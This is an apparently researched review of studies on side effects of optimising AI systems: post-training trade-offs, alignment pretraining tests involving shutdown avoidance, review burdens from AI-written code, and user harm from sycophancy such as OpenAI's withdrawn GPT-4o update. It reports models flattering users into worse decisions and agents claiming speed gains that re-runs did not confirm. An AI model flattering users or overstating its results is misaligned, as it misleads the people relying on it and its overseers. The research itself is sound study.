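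The smallest changes are hard to interpret. All six models trained for software repair did worse on the sound benchmark, by 0.2 to 1 percentage point. Their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because each comparison uses the same result for the original model. If a few lucky guesses raised the original model's score, all six would seem to have declined. Liu and colleagues tested only one submitted model for each combination of agent and task, so some of the larger changes may also reflect variation between runs.

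### Training itself or its target

These studies do not show whether further training generally damages other behaviours or whether the damage depends on what the model learns to do. Han used a control group to distinguish the two explanations. Han trained Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, to give short Korean answers without lists or headings. In one of three training runs, the median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han trained the control models on the same 519 prompts with the same settings, but used the original long answers instead of the short rewrites.

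Han then gave the models 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The context for these questions did not provide the answer, so the correct response was "unknown", but the original model named someone 18.6% of the time. Training on the short answers raised this rate by 1.34, 0.46 and 0.65 percentage points in the three runs. In the control runs it fell by 1.39, 1.60 and 1.60 points. The gap between the averages was 2.34 points, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.60.

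Compared with the original model, only one of the three runs showed a clear increase in answers. This comparison understates the effect of the new style, because training on these prompts with the original answers made the model more cautious, and the short rewrites more than cancelled that benefit. The additional answers were mostly stereotyped because most of the model's answers to such questions already were.

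It remains unclear which feature of the rewrites mattered. Models trained on the original answers, cut to the same short length, fell between the two groups. Han also tried short answers that kept their expressions of doubt, but the three runs gave changes of −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, too scattered to support a conclusion.

The new style also affected investment guidance, where the model should mention risks such as losing the sum invested. A strict detector found the required warnings in 27.6% of cases before the training and 6.1% afterwards. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 400 or 800 characters, the gap between them shrank from about 22 points to between 3 and 5, and at 100 or 200 characters it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the loss therefore came from the shorter answers, but further training on answers that contained the warnings raised the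 rate to 94.5% while keeping answers shorter than the original model's. These results are less certain than those on social bias, because Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced the stored responses.

Post-training also seems to make models worse at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the choices participants made. Base models predicted these choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

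The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The gap has grown, however. Among instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap does not prove that newer post-trained models predict people worse than older ones did.

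This loss matters to researchers who use models in place of human participants or want to simulate patients or pupils. The same change may help someone who wants a correct answer, since reasoning training discourages the mistakes that people make. Further training can also improve a model's predictions of human behaviour when it targets them. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from some of these experiments, became better at predicting people's behaviour on tasks it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

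### Methods that keep the loss small

If interfering gradients make a behaviour worse, developers can remove the part of each training step that interferes. In the two-weight example, the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the instruction-following gradient is (1, −1). Subtracting the part of the safety gradient that lies along the instruction-following gradient leaves (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to (1, −1). A step of 0.1 then lowers the safety loss by 0.45 instead of 0.5 and, to a first approximation, leaves instruction-following unchanged.

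Sun and colleagues applied this method, gradient projection, to two models during safety training. They used up to 200 examples for each ability they wanted to protect and updated the protected directions as the weights changed. These are their results for training in two stages, first on example answers and then on preferences:

| Score (%) | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with projection |
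|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, resisting harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, general knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, projection prevented nearly all of the loss in instruction-following without reducing safety on this measure. On Llama, it prevented about 60% of the loss, but safety was 5 points lower than without projection. The small differences in general knowledge may be noise. In the comparison that Sun and colleagues timed, projection increased training time from just under two hours to nearly three, though mixing in general training data took over four.

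The protection covers only abilities that the examples represent. When the researchers protected truthfulness alone in Qwen, its factual accuracy recovered from 1.6% to 3.2%, close to the original 3.3%, but its instruction-following score was 1.5 points lower than after ordinary training.

Developers can also change the text from which a model first learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before any post-training, the added documents cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

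The researchers report that, after identical post-training, the models with these documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability benchmarks, but averaging their published scores gives a loss of about 4.6 points for the worst version, which had the documents throughout its training. That version lost 11 points on each of two reasoning benchmarks, ARC Easy and PIQA, and nothing on instruction-following. Two other versions, which had the documents only near the end of training, lost 2 points on ARC Easy and 6 on the general knowledge test MMLU. The researchers trained each version only once because of the expense, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The small average loss is encouraging, but some abilities may have declined much more than the average.

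### What decides whether a loss appears

Training fewer weights does not reliably prevent a loss, because the damage also depends on the direction in which the weights change. Yuan trained a small add-on equal in size to 0.034% of the model's weights, and routing accuracy still fell by 30 points. When Sun and colleagues tried a similar add-on in Qwen's two-stage safety training, the model's instruction-following score dropped to 29.4%, compared with 51.9% after ordinary training.

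Including a task in the training data doesn't guarantee that accuracy on it will hold either. In Yuan's experiment, tool calls became less accurate even though the training pairs included them, while extraction, which the pairs did not include, was almost unaffected.

The direction of the new training matters more. A behaviour is likely to weaken when the new target conflicts with something that behaviour needs, as short answers did with investment warnings. The best evidence comes from Han's control group, where changing only the target text reversed the effect on caution, and from gradient projection, where removing the conflicting part of each training step prevented much of the loss.

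What happens to a behaviour that training did not target depends on whether developers thought beforehand to protect it. Tice and colleagues found that their best-behaved model made misaligned choices slightly more often after ordinary post-training, even though that stage included safety examples. They attribute this to what the examples covered, which was mainly misuse and toxic language, with little on deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

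## Software: work moved from writing code to reviewing and maintaining it

An AI model can also make more work for the people who handle its output. Researchers have studied this most closely in software, because programmers keep their work on platforms such as GitHub, which record who wrote, reviewed and later changed each line.

### The path of a code change

A programmer edits files and saves the result as a commit, a labelled set of changes that others can undo. The programmer then submits one or more commits in a pull request, which is a request to the project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, to accept the changes. Automatic tests run on the new code, and another programmer usually reads it and approves it, comments or asks for revisions. The maintainers then merge it into the main version of the program. Later they package many merged changes into a release that users can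 install.

After code is merged, someone has to maintain it by fixing its faults and adapting it to new needs. If a merged change causes trouble, the maintainers may revert (remove) it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software.

Each common measure covers only part of this path:

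| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench score | Whether a change passes a fixed set of tests | Review and maintenance |
| Lines of code or commits | How much someone wrote | Whether anyone accepted or needed it |
| Merged pull requests | How many changes maintainers accepted | Reviewers' effort, and faults they missed |
| Releases | How many versions a project published | Whether people use them |
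| Reverts and later fixes | Visible trouble after merging | Faults nobody has noticed, and time spent understanding the code |

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether code that passes a benchmark's tests would also be merged. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 proposed code changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They decided whether to merge each change as they would in their ordinary work, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

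Maintainers sometimes reject work that their colleagues would accept. To allow for this, METR also had the reviewers judge 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's error estimates don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which comes from only 47 patches, so the true baseline rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would still be large across that range, at roughly 17 to 30 points.

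The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the original problem and others because they broke code elsewhere. They also rejected working patches for poor quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

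METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The review was also somewhat artificial because maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

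METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task, although OpenAI's audit found that faulty tests were more common. It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among the models that led the field at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

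METR's study mainly shows that newer models produced more patches that maintainers would merge, but fewer than their test scores suggested. The study did not compare maintainers' workloads before and after the scores rose, so it does not show that those workloads grew. They could grow if a project invited more AI patches because of high scores, since maintainers would have to read and reject the bad ones.

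### How long finished work takes

A test score can also exaggerate the benefit of AI if programmers spend as long directing and correcting it as they would have spent writing the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR. The researchers recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

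Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured time included any changes that reviewers requested. Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into several.

The trial did not count reviewers' time, so it is evidence about the size of the benefit, not about whether work shifted to colleagues. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. The developers knew their code very well, and the projects had high standards, which left less for AI to contribute.

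The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore probably missed the largest time savings, and METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more now than it did in early 2025.

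Asking developers is not an easy substitute, because the first group badly misjudged its own speed. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier misjudgement.

### A company that doubled its merged pull requests

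Colleagues' work is easier to see in the records of a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

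Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The increase was slightly larger on the company's own measure, at 2.31 times.

The early adopters had already been far more productive than other developers, so He and colleagues could not simply compare the two groups. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while these colleagues go from 20 to 24. Relative to these colleagues, the developer's output rose by 25% (30/24), and only this excess counts as the effect of AI. The announcement reached everyone at once, but developers started using AI at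 different times, which helps to separate the two effects.

Measured this way, output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the rise did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the rise. But AI tools can write verbose code, so longer pull requests do not prove that developers did more useful work.

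Review did not keep pace. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025, those figures imply roughly the following, though the shares and the totals may not start from exactly the same month:

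| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the period, up from about 19%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

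He and colleagues divide the growth in pull requests by the growth in reviewers and conclude that the load on each reviewer doubled. The load rose by a factor of about 1.6 if one counts only the pull requests that a human reviewed.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Part of that rise may reflect a switch from Cursor, another AI coding tool, whose costs these figures exclude.

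This is the clearest measured case in software of work shifting from writing code to reviewing it, because writing code faster creates more to review. Every pull request needs a review, so when developers write them faster, their colleagues must either review more or review less carefully. At this company they did both, and a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure either change.

### What the company's records leave uncertain

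The direction of the effect on output is more certain than its size. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and a developer who started using AI might have begun working differently in the same month for other reasons. The average increase after adoption is 42% in the baseline model used by He and colleagues, and 22% when they compare developers only within the same calendar month. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted. These give increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these two methods understate a gain that grows over time.

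The evidence on review is weaker in one respect, because it describes a single company over time without a comparison group. Management also chose to send more code through automatic review and, late in the period, to approve some pull requests automatically. A company that insisted on human review might have kept its standards and merged less.

The records also do not show that lighter review let in more faulty code. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were more likely to submit a fix, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by about the same margin. They were busier in general, so the extra fixes are not evidence of more faults.

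These measures can miss damage that builds up slowly. Developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes at April 2026 usage levels, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old or new code without the company's fault reports. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out that the code has become harder to maintain.

Maintainers of open-source projects have no duty to deal with every pull request and can leave some unread. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged 71% of them, and the researchers read 600 of those that were not merged. No human had meaningfully engaged with 38% of these 600, another 23% duplicated existing work, and failures in the projects' automated tests accounted for 17%. Without comparable figures for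 human contributors, these numbers do not show how much extra work the agents caused.

### More code, fewer extra releases

If review and the other later steps limit output, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and records of their AI use. The study matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

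They estimated the effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| Type of output | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

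Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which AI output and human effort complement each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next step.

A simplified version with one step and equal weights shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

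Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. To raise output further, a company would need more human effort at the later step, or tools that replace that effort.

A manager who treated commits as finished work would greatly overstate the gain. The smaller gain in releases than in commits does not by itself show that work shifted to reviewers, because Demirer and colleagues did not measure reviewers' workload. Releases also vary in size, so each one might now contain more.

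The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen by varying amounts since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data do not cover software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### Quality after merging

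Even merged code may not do what its author claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 merged changes in which AI agents had tried to make software faster. A count of merged pull requests would record all 30 as successes, but only 18 delivered the claimed improvement. Three produced a smaller gain than the agent had claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small, and the researchers did not re-run human changes for comparison.

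The evidence on whether agents' code causes more trouble than human code is mixed. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found larger differences between agents than between agents and people:

| Author | Pull requests reverted within 90 days | Difference from humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Significantly lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Not significant |
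| Cursor | 11.4% | Not significant |
| Humans | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 14.5% | Significantly higher |

None of the five agents needed more follow-up changes per line than human contributors in the same projects. Pull requests from agents were also less likely than those from humans to contain code patterns associated with security faults (2.9% versus 4.6%). These results count against the view that AI code generally creates more maintenance. But users chose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have received easier work. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and 90 days is too short to reveal some problems.

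Other researchers have measured how long merged lines survive before someone changes them, with conflicting results. Rahman and colleagues describe one study in which human-written lines survived longer than any agent's, and another in which the rates were similar but agents' code needed more fixes. To see whether method explained such differences, they analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways.

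Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to survive longer than human code, and the choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code, but only three did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, no more than chance would produce.

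If one project reformats a file and changes 5,000 of Devin's lines in a single commit, treating the lines as independent counts one team's decision as 5,000 pieces of evidence. People may also leave a line alone because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it, so survival is an ambiguous sign of quality.

In every version of the analysis, people made most of the later changes to code written by agents. That alone does not show that agents add to people's work, since people also maintain code written by other people.

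*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how hard AI-assisted code is for a new programmer to extend. The preregistered experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

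In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI, though that comparison was not randomised. The new participants then took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether the program they received had been written with or without AI, so in this experiment the time AI saved one programmer did not become extra work for the next.

This experiment is good evidence against a large maintenance burden in a small application. Random assignment avoids a problem in the studies of public projects, where different tools receive different tasks. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a smaller burden. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes the code-quality measure used in the experiment, though the researchers also measured completion time.

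The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when programmers wrote or closely supervised most of the code. At He and colleagues' company, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label by the end of the period, and nearly a third had no human reviewer. An experiment on that kind of code would need second-phase participants to extend programs that no person had read closely. Its results would also depend on whether programmers could still do this without AI.

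## Costs borne by users and by groups hidden in the average

A change that raises an AI system's score can also leave its users worse off. They may be slow to notice, because the same change often makes the system more pleasant or helpful at the time. Someone may enjoy a conversation that makes a bad decision feel right, or finish an exercise without learning how to do it. When results improve for most users, they can also get worse for a smaller group without lowering the average.

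### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

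Before release, the update mostly looked good in OpenAI's offline tests of coding, mathematics, personality and general usefulness. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judged this from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users.

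No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The company blames the way it combined its reward signals, the scores that determine which responses a model learns to favour during reinforcement learning. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

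Changes that are harmless alone can combine to favor flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If one change gives approval 20% of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change with the same effect would also be harmless alone, but together they give approval 40% of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

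The update looks like a gain on one measure and a loss on another, since users apparently approved of the new version but it flattered them more than the old one did. It is less certain that the same change caused both. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people acted on bad advice.

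OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help when people come to regret advice they once liked, but it won't help when they never find out that the advice was bad.

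### What flattering advice does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how flattery affects people in conflict with someone else. In two of its three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, on scales of 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

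| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly affected these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to return to their source.

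These numbers compare flattery with criticism, because the experiments had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Flattery may have made participants more certain, or criticism may have made them less certain, and the design can't separate the two. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

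The researchers also measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On statements describing harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature, the average was 47%. But the second figure counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 1,432 out of 6,560, so roughly one reply in ten approved outright. Many of the other replies may still have encouraged the user, given how people read neutral answers.

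None of the companies commented directly on the study, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report. The models in the study included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, both now old.

### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know whether its advice is better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten of 30 possible decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest a sum or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one told to help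 them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann expected that this might push people further towards what they already favoured, which they call polarisation. If people who lean towards generosity give $2.00 on average and the others give $0.80, the gap is $1.20. A chat would polarise choices if it widened the gap to $1.60, with averages of $2.20 and $0.60, and would reduce polarisation if it narrowed the gap to $0.80, with averages of $1.80 and $1.00.

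After the chats, choices moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would push choices further apart.

Extra flattery, however, cancelled much or all of the ordinary chatbot's pull towards the middle. The gap between the two sides was larger with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, and statistically indistinguishable from the gap without any chat. The extra flattery therefore did not leave people more divided than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot gave enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

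An average over 30 tasks could hide some in which flattery does harm. The ordinary chatbot brought choices significantly closer together in ten tasks and moved them significantly further apart in one. At the 10% significance level the researchers used for this count, chance alone would produce about three significant results among 30 tasks, split between the two directions, so the one exception does not indicate a special danger in that task.

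It is less clear whether the result extends to quarrels, because the decisions in this experiment took a few minutes, mostly involved small sums and rarely touched on whether the participant was a decent person. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but a typical moral task was to divide $3 with a stranger. Convergence also isn't always an improvement, because two people may have good reason to choose differently on a question of taste.

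Research on other subjects gives mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on attitudes to four divisive political issues, though models instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes changed those attitudes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarizes work by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help stopped people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

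In a third task, people try to discover a hidden rule. In the classic version, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 may guess "even numbers that rise by two" when the rule is only "rising numbers". More examples that fit the guess never expose the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used this kind of task with 557 people to compare a standard chatbot with feedback that confirmed or contradicted their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work on this task as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as supporting what one already believes.

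### How much flattery people want

If people always preferred more flattery, any developer who trained on their ratings would produce ever more of it. Naveed and Fain studied this with four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. One version had to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had to be agreeable, mildly or strongly. The researchers first tested how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how accurate its answers remained after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged them. These are the results for three of the versions:

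| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accuracy under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strong agreement | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people each discussed contested policies with one of four versions of an AI system, and in another, 198 people each used one of the versions for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two agreeable versions got no better ratings than the version without special instructions.

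The accurate version may have lost points for its manner, because it was also instructed to point out weak reasoning and disagree when appropriate. A more tactful version might have been just as accurate and better liked.

The ratings also did not reflect any difference in the result. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, which another AI model graded. But with about 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. People who talked to the accurate version more often became less confident in their opinions, which may be a benefit if they had been too confident.

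In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that people like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. They found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

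People may want more flattery when the subject is personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with AI over several weeks. Sycophantic AI made them feel good at the time, but the study found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to their real relationships, benefits that support from other people typically brings. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. A person describing a quarrel may mainly want comfort rather than the right answer they would want when estimating a tax bill, so a developer can't assume that ratings from one kind of conversation apply to the other.

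### Better practice and a worse exam

Help with a task can also improve immediate results but worsen later ones. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in mathematics lessons in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised without AI, while others used either GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot, or GPT Tutor, which guided them through the reasoning step by step. The pupils then took an exam without AI.

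During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher, according to a summary on the website Live in the Future. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while Bastani and colleagues found that the tutoring version essentially removed this harm. These are relative differences. If pupils without AI had scored 30 out of 100 both times, the results would be:

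| | Practice with the tool | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | about 30 |

GPT Base caused harm that practice scores did not show, because it raised those scores but lowered exam scores relative to a suitable comparison group. Pupils who used GPT Tutor did far better in practice but about the same as the others in the exam, so treating practice scores as a measure of learning would overstate their gain.

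Copying probably explains the difference. Live in the Future reports that it was significantly more common with GPT Base. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Programmers in METR's first trial similarly overestimated their own speed.

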